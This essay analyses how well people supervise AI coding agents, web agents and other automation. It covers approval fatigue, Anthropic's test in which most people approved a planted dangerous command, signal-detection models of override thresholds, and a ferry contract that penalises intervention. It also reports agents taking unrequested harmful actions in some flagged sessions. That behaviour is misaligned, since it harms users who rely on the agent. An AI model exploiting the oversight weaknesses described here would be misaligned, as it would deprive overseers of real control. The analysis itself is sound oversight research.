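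A person can approve fewer commands and interrupt more often because interrupting an agent partly substitutes for approving its commands in advance. Suppose a job requires 100 commands, four of them mistakes. A new user gets 100 prompts, refuses three of the mistakes and approves the fourth, then notices it and interrupts. A year later, with prompts turned off, she interrupts three of the mistakes and misses the fourth. Her approvals have fallen from 97 to zero and her interruptions have risen from one to three, but she stops three mistakes instead of four.

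Anthropic suggests that interruptions rise because people are actively monitoring the agent and have better instincts for when to step in. That may be true, but the example shows that interruptions can rise even when supervision gets slightly worse. An interruption may also come too late, whereas refusing a command stops it before it does anything. This matters little for most actions, since Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of agent actions through its API for other companies' software appear irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

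Many interruptions have little to do with catching dangerous mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had received enough help to continue alone. Claude itself classified the reasons, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

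Experienced users are also a self-selected group. The approval and interruption figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a user had to average about five a day. People who distrusted the agent or found it useless had probably left before reaching that point. Some of the rise in automatic approval may come from cautious users leaving rather than from users becoming less cautious. Anthropic could separate these effects by following the same accounts from their first session to their 750th.

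The company acknowledges two other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder jobs, which need more human input, and the default settings steer newcomers towards approving each step. A default also influenced the drone operators who could choose how often their planner prompted them.

The averages also don't show how people with equal experience differ. If 40 per cent of sessions run without manual approval, 40 per cent of users might always work that way, or all users might do so 40 per cent of the time. A company could talk to a few people who never check anything, but it would have to change the product if everyone sometimes stopped checking.

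In the same study, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fall is compatible with the rise among customers because the staff figure tracks a period when the product was improving, while the customer figure counts interruptions per turn and compares people with different amounts of experience.

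### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people catch an agent's errors, which neither of the previous studies shows. The researchers built 16 websites, each with a different dark pattern. A dark pattern is a design that steers people into choices against their interests, such as a box already ticked to share their data.

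Twenty-two people completed eight of sixteen tasks on their own and supervised OpenAI's web agent Operator on the other eight. The researchers didn't tell them what the study was about. When supervising, participants watched a recording of Operator at work. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as an objection.

Averaged over the 16 patterns, participants avoided the manipulation 72 per cent of the time when working alone and 85 per cent when supervising. Supervision produced better results on ten patterns, the same results on four and worse results on two. But Operator deserves much of the credit. In the researchers' earlier tests, it had avoided 11 of the 16 patterns by itself. On the other five, it had stopped to ask the user, and these were much harder for supervisors too:

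| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |
| Average of these five | 33% | 54% |

If Operator behaved the same way in the recordings, people let through almost half of the manipulations when the decision was theirs. They did better supervising than working alone, but their supervision was far from dependable. Each percentage for a single pattern comes from only about 11 people, so the differences between rows are rough estimates.

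Participants often avoided a trap without recognising it. They stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, they said no 66 per cent of the time after supervising and 59 per cent after working alone. Supervisors therefore seem to have avoided more traps because they intervened more readily, rather than because they got better at spotting manipulation.

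Some of the loss of awareness came from following the agent too closely. Several participants ignored everything on the page except the product Operator had chosen. Thirteen said they had to guess why Operator acted as it did. Eight said they switched between its written plan and the web page, and often missed actions as the screen changed.

Skipping a recording is also easier than abandoning a purchase one wants, so the study may overstate how often people would stop a live agent. On the other hand, participants used fictional personal details and might be more careful with their own. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes controlled studies of AI oversight more broadly for mostly using artificial checking tasks.

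### A test with dangerous commands

A much larger experiment measured how often people refuse a dangerous command when an agent asks for approval. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

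Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that reviews actions in place of the user, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89 per cent.

Auto mode also refused almost all the commands that testers refused. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 per cent with auto mode alone to 89.6 per cent.

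Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Their attention seems to have worn off, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show how much people differ. About one tester in seven might catch almost every such command while the rest catch almost none, or every tester might have a one-in-seven chance of catching each one. Selecting good supervisors would help an employer only in the first case. Testing the same people with several dangerous commands spread over weeks would help distinguish the two.

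Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Its account also omits how often testers and auto mode refused harmless commands, which matters because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless. The testers had nothing of their own at risk. Professional developers might be more careful with their own code, or less careful when a deadline is close. These doubts make the exact gap uncertain, but the bias would have to be very large for manual approval to be dependable when the measured figure was 14 per cent.

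Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

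### Checking the finished work

Someone who approves everything along the way might still catch a mistake at the end. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* by asking 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that the automated checks missed.

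Participants easily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they were highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem, while others saw evidence of the defect and misinterpreted it. Someone reading a log of their activity might therefore have thought they were supervising carefully.

Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One checked the agent's work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing well. Another became careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. People get few such reminders when an agent, like other reliable automation, seldom fails visibly.

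### When consent becomes routine

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic says this suggests that many people click without reading, but the approval rate alone does not show that, because a perfect supervisor would approve 99 per cent of commands if 99 per cent were harmless.

Real users refuse about 3 per cent of prompts. If they chose those prompts at random, they would catch about 3 per cent of the dangerous ones. The testers in the experiment caught about 5 per cent after 50 prompts, which is hardly better than chance if they refused ordinary prompts about as often as real users do. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary prompts, so this can't be checked.

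The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. Plans are easier to disagree with than commands, since a user may just prefer another approach, so the higher rate doesn't prove that users check plans more carefully. It does show that they are willing to reject the agent's proposals, and that their low refusal rate for commands isn't simply deference.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time, so their approvals could reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than growing trust. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". Drone operators could ignore their planner's prompts and carry on, but a coding agent waiting for permission can't continue, so clicking yes is the quickest way to get back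 to work.

Reading the prompt does not always help either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents' problems with files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information; some reports fell into both categories. For example, a short command to run a setup script looks harmless, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

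People who approve an agent's actions one at a time can also miss the overall result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that an action can be acceptable by itself but complete something the user has forbidden. The paper tests a redesigned approval screen that shows the consequence of the next action. People who used it approved fewer unsafe actions than people who saw the same evidence in a log, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

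Many users turn off permission prompts. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic. Nearly half of active command-line users had written standing rules that allowed almost any command. These users may go weeks without refusing anything because a rule they wrote months earlier approves every request automatically. So a low override rate can reflect an old setting rather than how closely the person is supervising the agent now.

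An organisation that relies on a person to approve every action would be wrong to assume that the person will stop most of the harmful ones. The testers who had answered 50 prompts stopped only about one dangerous command in 20. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) argues that routine approval supplies no oversight at all, which is slightly too strong because even these testers stopped some dangerous commands.

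Faas and colleagues also followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference. People who approve harmless commands all day have a similar problem, because they get no sign that reading the commands was worthwhile.

Auto mode leaves people with fewer decisions, but some of them are harder. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes asking the user for approval. Rare prompts may get more attention than constant ones, but the user may have to judge an action after hours of work that nobody watched. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment did not measure how well people do this, because it tested a single dangerous command among routine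 prompts, not a deliberate review of a few important actions.

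## How differences between operators change a safety estimate

Most of the studies so far measured only one kind of operator error. Every figure in an invented example is known, so the example can show how much differences between operators affect safety.

### Three operators and one machine

Suppose a machine takes 100,000 actions and gets 100 of them wrong. Before each action takes effect, the operator sees signs of trouble that add up to a score. Scores for correct actions follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for wrong actions follow a curve with the same spread but an average of 2. The curves overlap, so a correct action sometimes scores higher than a wrong one. The operator overrides the machine whenever the score is above their intervention threshold.

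This is the basic model of signal detection theory. The operator's discrimination, *d*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly describes monitoring as a process in which evidence builds up until it warrants intervention.

Three operators all have a discrimination of 2. The eager one intervenes at a score of 1, the moderate one at 2 and the reluctant one at 3. Half of the 100 wrong actions score below 2, so the moderate operator misses 50. About 2.3 per cent of the 99,900 right actions score above 2, so the same operator makes about 2,270 needless overrides. In this example, every missed override causes one accident, and a needless override occasionally causes one.

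| | Eager (threshold 1) | Moderate (threshold 2) | Reluctant (threshold 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed overrides | 16 | 50 | 84 |
| Needless overrides | 15,850 | 2,270 | 135 |
| Share of all actions overridden | 16% | 2.3% | 0.15% |
| Accidents if 1 needless override in 100 causes one | 174 | 73 | 85 |
| Accidents if 1 needless override in 500 causes one | 48 | 55 | 84 |

Without an operator, there would be 100 accidents. The eager operator catches 84 wrong actions, but if 1 in 100 needless overrides causes an accident, the system is still much more dangerous with this operator than with none. If only 1 in 500 does, the eager operator is the safest of the three.

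The eager operator is safest if fewer than about 1 in 400 needless overrides cause an accident, the reluctant operator is safest if more than about 1 in 63 do, and the moderate operator is safest between those rates. Ranking the three therefore requires a fair estimate of how often a needless override causes an accident, which depends on the job. A British signaller's needless override usually just delays trains, while a driver who brakes hard needlessly on a busy motorway may be hit from behind.

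### Finding the best threshold

Let *p* be the share of the machine's actions that are wrong, and *q* the chance that a needless override causes an accident. Lowering the threshold *t* slightly catches a few more wrong actions and interrupts a few more right ones. At the best threshold, the accidents this would prevent equal the accidents it would cause:

*p* × f(*t* − *d*) = (1 − *p*) × *q* × f(*t*)

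Here f is the height of the normal curve with average 0, which is proportional to e^(−*t*²/2). Dividing both sides by *p* × f(*t*) gives e^(*dt* − *d*²/2) on the left and (1 − *p*)*q*/*p* on the right. Taking logarithms and solving for *t* gives:

best threshold = *d*/2 + ln[(1 − *p*)*q*/*p*]/*d*

If 1 needless override in 100 causes an accident, the best threshold is 2.15, which results in about 72 accidents. If 1 in 500 does, the best threshold is 1.35, which results in about 43. The moderate operator is close to ideal in the first case but has about 11 more accidents than the ideal in the second. The choice of threshold depends only on how harmful missed and needless overrides are relative to each other. For example, the best threshold would still be 1.35 if 1 missed override in 10 and 1 needless override in 5,000 led to an accident.

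In *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) give a more general version of the formula that allows any set of rewards and penalties. They measure the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves, so their formula lacks the *d*/2 term. They also stress that a threshold can be optimal only for a stated goal.

If the goal were to make as few errors as possible, and a needless override counted as just as bad as a miss, *q* would be 1 and the best threshold would be 4.45. An operator who used that threshold would catch fewer than 1 of the 100 wrong actions and still be right 99.9 per cent of the time, so accuracy is a very poor guide when failures are rare. Even when failures are common, accuracy can hide a change in behaviour. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that people working with different designs of AI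 advice had similar accuracy, but one design led them to act on weaker evidence.

By the same formula, if 1 needless override in 500 causes an accident and the machine's error rate falls from 1 in 1,000 actions to 1 in 10,000, the best threshold rises from 1.35 to 2.50. An ideal operator with the same skill as before then catches 31 per cent of the wrong actions instead of 74 per cent, and supervision cuts accidents by 18 per cent instead of 57 per cent. An operator may therefore be right to intervene less with a better machine, but the employer can expect supervision to prevent a smaller share of accidents.

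### What a mixed team costs

If the eager, moderate and reluctant operators share the work equally, together they catch 50 of the 100 wrong actions and needlessly override about 6 per cent of the right ones. If all three used a threshold of about 1.55, they would make the same number of needless overrides but catch about 67 wrong actions. They would catch about 17 more because they share a threshold, even though none of them has become better at detecting wrong actions.

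The reason is that the share of wrong actions caught, plotted against the share of right actions overridden, climbs steeply and then flattens. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 catches 34 more wrong actions and adds about 2,140 needless overrides, or 63 for each extra catch. Lowering it from 2 to 1 catches another 34 but adds about 13,580, or roughly 400 for each. The eager operator therefore makes about 400 needless overrides for each of these last catches, when the reluctant operator could add the same number of catches with 63 each. The mixed team's result is an average of several points on this curve, and such an average always lies below a curve that bends this way.

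A safety analyst who models a typical operator could easily overlook the effect of these differences. Using the team's average threshold of 2, the analyst would predict 73 accidents if 1 in 100 needless overrides causes an accident. The actual team would have about 111, which is worse than leaving the machine alone. If 1 in 500 causes an accident, the prediction is 55 and the actual figure is about 62. The analyst would predict the number of misses correctly because the eager and reluctant operators balance each other out. The whole error comes from needless overrides, most of which one person makes.

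Pooling the team's results also makes its members look less able than they are. The combined figures give a discrimination of 1.55 instead of 2. Morey et al. (2008) warned of this kind of distortion in memory research, where psychologists routinely combine results across people. A manager who made the same mistake might train everyone to recognise faults when they needed an agreed point at which to step in.

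The same problem arises when one person's threshold drifts from day to day. According to *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, such fluctuations cause measurements to understate people's ability to tell things apart. The signaller at the Darlington desk intervened very differently on two similar afternoons, so pooling his data may cause the same error as pooling data from different operators.

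Agreement between operators helps only if they agree on a sensible threshold for overriding. If all three became as quick to override as the first, and 1 needless override in 100 caused an accident, accidents would rise from 111 to 174. An organisation that doesn't know how much harm its overrides cause may do less damage by tolerating some differences between operators than by training them all to use the wrong threshold.

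### When operators differ in skill

The three operators were equally good at telling wrong actions from right ones, but real operators, like the bail judges, differ in skill. In *The Impact of Speed and Bias on the Cognitive Processes of Experts* (2017), a study of decisions about medical images, novices had a discrimination of 1.45 when told to be accurate. People with medical training scored 2.22 or 2.73, depending on how many training rotations they had done. A value of 2 is therefore realistic for someone with some training and a clear image.

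People checking automated advice can do far worse. In an experiment reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an aid's recommended manoeuvre 75.3 per cent of the time when it was right and 56.6 per cent when it was wrong. Those rates imply a discrimination of only about 0.5, though this may be a slight underestimate because it too combines different people.

If 1 needless override in 500 causes an accident, the best that operators at each level could achieve with the invented machine is:

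| Discrimination | Best threshold | Wrong actions caught, out of 100 | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.63 | 13 | 97 |
| 1.45 | 1.20 | 60 | 63 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 74 | 43 |
| 2.73 | 1.62 | 87 | 24 |

At a discrimination of 0.5, an operator with the best possible threshold prevents 3 accidents in 100. Raising discrimination from the novices' level to that of the most experienced group prevents 39 more, several times what the moderate operator could gain by adjusting the threshold.

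The best threshold also varies with skill, which complicates the case for uniform teams. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) studied radiologists diagnosing pneumonia, a task that involved no automation but had the same two kinds of error. According to their model, the radiologists regarded a missed case as worse than a false diagnosis, so the less skilled ones, who were less sure of what they saw, did well to set lower thresholds and diagnose pneumonia when in doubt.

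Health Imaging reported that a patient's chance of a pneumonia diagnosis rose from 8.9 per cent with a radiologist at the 10th percentile to 12.3 per cent with one at the 90th, while the chance of a missed diagnosis rose from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent. Chan and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the variation in diagnoses to skill. Stanford FSI's *Missed diagnoses* reports that skill accounts for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in missed cases, and that the study included more than 4 million potential cases.

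Chan and colleagues found that improving skill worked better than giving everyone the same guideline. Two operators with very different override rates may each have the right threshold for their own ability, and a rule that made them override at the same rate would make at least one of them perform worse. The invented team's gain from uniformity applies only to people of similar skill.

### How many operators and how many failures

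Suppose one operator in ten has a dangerous habit, such as hardly ever stepping in. If a company tests a system with five randomly chosen operators before approving it, there is a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that none of them has the habit. The company would need to test 29 operators to have at least a 95 per cent chance of including someone who does.

Engineers who inspect metal parts for cracks have faced this problem for decades. Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2023), in *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology*, re-examined a 1973 study that shaped NASA's figures for the crack sizes that most inspectors can be expected to find. The 1973 study used only five to seven inspectors for each method. Even with seven, there is a 48 per cent chance of including no one from a minority that makes up 10 per cent of inspectors.

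NASA tests each inspector individually for its more demanding inspections. In one approved test, the inspector has to find all of 29 cracks of the same size. Someone who misses 10 per cent of cracks would find all 29 less than 5 per cent of the time, so a perfect result shows, with 95 per cent confidence, a miss rate under 10 per cent.

An operator could take the same test on the job, but failures are rare there. If one action in 1,000 fails, 29 failures would occur in about 29,000 actions. Someone who supervises 200 actions a day would need 145 working days to see that many, and would have to catch every one. *Missing data as data* gives a rule of thumb that when no events occur in *n* trials, the upper limit on their rate is 3/*n*. By that rule, showing a miss rate under 1 per cent would take about 300 failures without a miss, which means supervising about 300,000 actions.

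Good operators will often fail a test that requires them to catch 29 system failures in a row. Someone who misses 5 per cent of failures has only a 23 per cent chance of passing. Failing the test is therefore only weak evidence of a high miss rate, although passing it is good evidence of a low one.

A test that counts only misses also encourages people to override everything. Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*, point out that an inspector who calls every part flawed will detect 100 per cent of flaws, so the test must also include sound parts. To miss fewer than 10 per cent of failures, an operator with a discrimination of 2 must use a threshold below about 0.72 and override almost a quarter of the machine's correct actions. If 1 needless override in 500 causes an accident, this operator has 57 accidents per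 100,000 actions, compared with 43 at the best threshold. If 1 in 100 does, the operator has 246.

A simulator can produce failures much faster, but people may behave differently when failures are common. If one simulated action in ten is wrong, the best threshold under the formula is about −1, which means overriding most of the machine's actions. Operators are unlikely to adjust that far, but those who adjust at all will look more vigilant in the simulator than they are at work, so a simulator measures discrimination better than it measures the threshold.

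Because 29 suitable cracks are often hard to produce, Koshti and colleagues propose a method that needs fewer by using the strength of the instrument's signal instead of a yes or no. Employers could do something similar by asking operators to rate how suspicious each of a set of recorded actions looks. A rating gives some information even about an action the operator would have let through, but it doesn't show what the operator would do under pressure, such as when a train is late and a manager is on the phone.

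### Why a second operator adds less than expected

If one operator misses half the failures, a second should in theory catch half of the rest. Two moderate operators who judge every action independently, with either able to override, would miss 25 wrong actions in 100 instead of 50. Part of this improvement comes from intervening more often, as their needless overrides also rise to about 4,490. A single operator who lowered their threshold for overriding until needless overrides reached that number would catch 62 wrong actions, compared with the pair's 75. The other 13 catches come from a second, independent view of the evidence.

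Two people looking at the same screen lose that separate view, because a misleading display lowers both their scores. If shared causes account for half of the random variation in each operator's score, the pair misses 33 wrong actions instead of 25. If they account for nine-tenths, the pair misses 43, and if they account for all of it, the second operator catches nothing that the first one misses. By the minister's account, three people handled the orders at Urda, but they may therefore have provided little more than one check.

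Pressure does harm in a different way, by raising the operators' thresholds. Suppose a manager anxious about delays persuades both operators to wait for stronger evidence, so that their thresholds rise from 2 to 3. Each now misses 84 of every 100 wrong actions. Even if they judge independently, the pair misses 71 of every 100, more than a single moderate operator who isn't under pressure. People may also relax because a colleague is watching, which raises both thresholds even without pressure.

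A second check can even make the result worse if people combine the two checks badly. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students sort good items from defective ones by the length of a rectangle on a screen, helped by a red or green light from an automated classifier. The combined discrimination of student and machine was 10 to 15 per cent below what ideal use of both would have given. When the task limited students' own discrimination to 1 and the machine's was 2.3, the combination reached 2.0, so those students would have done better to follow the light alone.

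Two operators improve safety most when they have different information and one can act without the other's consent. Two pilots with separate instruments meet these conditions better than two controllers sharing a display, but when aircraft are on a collision course, their manoeuvres must also be compatible.

### Fatigue, learning and overrides that fail

The invented operators don't tire, so their discrimination stays the same over time. Douer and Meyer's model also assumes constant discrimination, so they kept their sessions short. On a long shift, an operator may catch fewer failures because they have become worse at distinguishing failures from normal operation or because they need stronger evidence before intervening. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models that check other models' work, and notes that a single accuracy score can't separate the two causes.

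An override log may not reveal fatigue either. Suppose the moderate operator's discrimination falls from 2 to 1 during a night shift while the threshold stays at 2. Catches fall from 50 to 16 in 100, but total overrides fall by less than 2 per cent, because nearly all of them were needless. If discrimination stays at 2 and the threshold rises to 3 instead, catches again fall to 16, but overrides drop from about 2,320 to 150, which a supervisor would notice at once. The Claude Code testers who refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts could have changed in either way. A break might restore lost discrimination, while a higher threshold might call for a different kind of prompt.

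Operators also learn from feedback, which is lopsided. The moderate operator misses a failure about once in 2,000 actions and makes about 45 needless overrides for every miss. If each needless override brings a complaint about delay, the operator's threshold for overriding will probably rise gradually between accidents. If needless overrides stay invisible, as needless detentions do, one alarming miss can lower the threshold, with no feedback to raise it again. The best threshold also changes whenever a software update changes how often the machine fails, and the operator may not be told.

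The model also treats an override as a single decision that always works. McBride, Rogers and Fisk divide the management of automation errors into detecting, understanding and correcting them, but the formula includes only detection. Suppose one needed override in five fails. If 1 needless override in 500 causes an accident, these failures raise the eager operator's total from 48 to 64 and the moderate operator's from 55 to 65, so the advantage of stepping in early shrinks from 7 to 1.

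Timing makes this harder to calculate. An operator who waits another second for evidence can better tell whether the machine is wrong but has less time to correct it. In a car, waiting may therefore improve discrimination but make a successful override less likely, and a single fixed threshold can't represent the choice of how long to wait.

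## Attempts to change how often people override

How readily an operator intervenes depends partly on what the employer rewards and what the screen shows, so other people can try to change it. A contract for a Norwegian car ferry uses financial incentives to do this.

The route links Lavik and Oppedal on the E39, a trunk road north of Bergen. Ferry Shipping News (2024) ranked it Norway's ninth-largest ferry connection and reported that its operator, Fjord1, had signed a contract to automate 23 functions. Together these would let the ferries cross by themselves while staff watched from a control centre on land. According to Workboat365, Fjord1 planned to introduce automatic crossing and docking in 2027 and autonomous navigation in 2028.

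The national roads authority, Statens vegvesen, buys the ferry service and wants to speed up automation. Its tender rules, *Drift av riksvegferjesambandet E39 Lavik ‐ Oppedal* (2024), describe the new requirements as a possible catalyst for this. In an announcement by Fjord1, the authority's ferry director, Dag Hole, said it had traditionally used its purchasing power this way, first for zero-emission ferries and now for automated ones.

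### A penalty for taking the controls

Automation counted for 30 per cent of each bid's score, and assessors gave credit for the least possible human intervention. Bidders also had to commit to having particular functions working on each ferry by 1 January of a given year. The tender rules confirm that breaking these commitments brings sanctions, but they leave the details to an annex. The quotas and sums come from an opinion piece by safety researchers in Teknisk Ukeblad, a Norwegian engineering magazine, which says Fjord1 must log every human intervention:

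| | From 2027 | By 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Departures without any intervention | At least 10% | 80% |
| Consecutive days without any intervention | 5 | 20 |
| Deduction for falling too far short | NOK 12 million | Higher, after rising every year |

The deductions could total NOK 240 million, or an average of NOK 30 million each if Fjord1 incurred one every year from 2027 to 2034.

The requirement for consecutive days may be much harder to meet than the one for departures. A ferry that makes 25 crossings a day, with operators intervening at random in 1 crossing in 100, would easily meet the 80 per cent quota. But a given stretch of 20 days would include 500 crossings and have less than a 1 per cent chance of passing without an intervention. The chance of completing at least one such stretch within a year would be slightly less than even. An operator on the nineteenth day would also know that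 intervening would restart the count.

The researchers expect crews to act in obvious danger regardless of the deductions. But they object that the deductions will make operators less likely to step in when they have only a vague feeling that something is wrong. Their earlier studies found that pressure from ferry contracts affected crews' decisions, such as sailing a little faster to keep to the timetable. That was a different kind of pressure, but the finding makes their prediction plausible.

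A small penalty for each override could have a large effect. The invented machine gets 1 action in 1,000 wrong, and 1 needless override in 500 causes an accident. An ideal operator with a discrimination of 2 intervenes when the score reaches 1.35, and there are about 43 accidents in 100,000 actions. If the operator dislikes the penalty as much as a 1 per cent chance of an accident, the threshold rises to about 2.25. Needless overrides then fall from about 8,900 to 1,200, but 34 more wrong actions get through, all with scores in the doubtful range between the two thresholds, and accidents rise to about 62.

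The same pressure would help if crews intervened far too readily and their needless overrides were dangerous, but nobody has published figures showing that ferry crews do this. A count of crossings without intervention can also be a legitimate test of the technology. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), Herrmann argues that if users have to intervene again and again, it would be better to replace or reconfigure the system. But the ferry's count falls both when the automation is poor and when a captain is cautious, and the deduction is the same in either case.

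The researchers' second objection is that crews need to practise taking over, because captains who don't steer get worse at it. Under the quota for departures, Fjord1 could still set aside up to 90 per cent of crossings for manual practice at first, and 20 per cent by 2034. The requirement for consecutive days is stricter, because any manual practice during those days would end the run.

The contract may also narrow the differences between captains. If five captains share the crossings equally and one intervenes every time, that captain uses up the 20 per cent allowance for 2034. Fjord1 would have a strong reason to press that captain to intervene less, but none to find out whether another captain was missing failures. The deductions therefore push the most cautious captains to intervene about as often as the others, without making anyone better at recognising trouble.

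It is too early to know how the deductions affect crews in practice. Shippax's *Fjord1 to begin operations on busy E39 corridor* reported that the company would take over the route on 1 September 2026 without its four new ferries, which were delayed at a Turkish shipyard. Statens vegvesen could still reduce the risk by exempting practice from the deductions and by having engineers replay each intervention to estimate what the ferry would have done otherwise.

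### An alert that discouraged intervention

A change to the screen can also affect how readily people step in. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) had 24 people play remote supervisors of driverless cars. Participants watched videos of three, five, seven or nine cars at a time, in four 15-minute trials. When a car seemed stuck, they could call in an imaginary remote driver to take over.

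Each car's panel showed the car's forward view, a text message giving the reason for the stop and a timer counting how long the car had been still. The panel's border turned amber once the car had been still for ten seconds. The instructions said amber marked a stop that the car's system predicted would be temporary.

In each trial, the researchers left out the amber alert for the last stop of one car. Half of these stops were "call dilemmas", situations designed to prompt an intervention, such as a car staying put after the light turned green. The other half were distractors that participants should have ignored. Participants intervened more often without the alert, both in the dilemmas (p = 0.004) and in the distractors (p = 0.002), although the researchers had expected them to miss more problems.

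The paper's subtitle mentions only the reduction in unnecessary interventions, but the alert also reduced the ones that the researchers had wanted to prompt. Since both kinds fell, the alert probably made people less willing to intervene in general rather than better at judging when to do so. It is less certain that the alert suppressed interventions that were needed, because the dilemmas were designed to tempt people to step in, and some of the cars might have started moving on their own.

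The experiment also tested the effect of removing an alert that participants had learned to expect, which is narrower than the benefit of adding one. The absence of amber may have looked like a fault. A green border meant that the car was moving, so if it stayed green while the video and timer showed a stationary car, the supervisor had good reason to suspect that something was wrong. A fairer test would compare people who had never seen the alert with people who always had it. The missing alerts also came at the end of a trial, when participants may have been more tired or impatient.

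Bogg and Birrell attribute the unnecessary interventions to action bias, a preference for doing something over waiting, and to the mental tension of an unfinished event. The chance of an intervention did rise steeply with the length of the stop (correlation 0.83). But duration was also a real clue, because the dilemmas lasted 51 seconds on average, compared with about 20 for the average stop. One participant explained that a deliberate stop looked more and more like a malfunction as time passed without news, which is a reasonable inference from the evidence on the screen.

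Passengers were getting in or out during 54 per cent of the unnecessary interventions. These stops were long, and the supervisor couldn't see the passengers' progress. Participants suggested adding a camera inside the car or messages reporting that progress. Either could improve discrimination by helping supervisors tell a slow passenger from a stuck car.

Many participants liked the timer. Bogg and Birrell call it essential, but they never tested people without it, so they can't show what effect it had. It may have helped people recognise stuck cars, or encouraged them to intervene by drawing attention to every passing second.

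The car's text messages had the strongest influence. Participants intervened 92 per cent of the time when a message requested help, and left the car alone 94 per cent of the time when there was no request. This works well if the car can detect when it is stuck. Bogg and Birrell recommend a reassuring message when the car is performing as expected and no message when it is uncertain. However, a car that failed to detect a problem would then send its supervisor a reassuring message when it needed help.

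### Assigning the level of automation

Another way to change override rates is to adjust how much of the work the automation does. Drone operators who could set their own prompts did no better overall, and their choices depended partly on the default. *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* reports two experiments relevant to whether people should choose their own settings.

In two experiments, students judged whether flashes and tones were short or long, with help from a machine that was right 90 per cent of the time. In the first, 36 students could choose among four levels of automation and switch at any time. In the second, the researchers assigned each of 32 other students to one of two levels. Half answered first, then saw the machine's answer and could change their own. For the other half, the machine's answer stood unless they vetoed it.

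Discrimination was generally better in the second experiment, where students were assigned a level, than in the first, where they chose one (2.84 against 2.16 for tones and 1.37 against 1.14 for flashes). The paper suggests that choosing a level was an extra task, or that students preferred a way of working that didn't suit them. But these were separate experiments, and students weren't randomly assigned to have a choice or not. The averages for the first experiment also include answers students gave before seeing the machine's, while those for the second include only final answers. The advantage of assigning levels may therefore be much smaller than it looks.

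The comparison within the second experiment is stronger, because the researchers assigned the two levels at random:

| Assigned level | Average discrimination | Standard deviation between students |
|---|---|---|
| Student answers first | 1.77 | 0.69 |
| Machine's answer stands unless vetoed | 2.27 | 0.38 |

The veto arrangement gave better results and left much smaller differences between people, but this doesn't show that students in the veto group had become better at spotting the machine's mistakes. A machine that correctly classifies 90 per cent of both targets and non-targets has a discrimination of about 2.56, so on average these students would have done slightly better by never using the veto.

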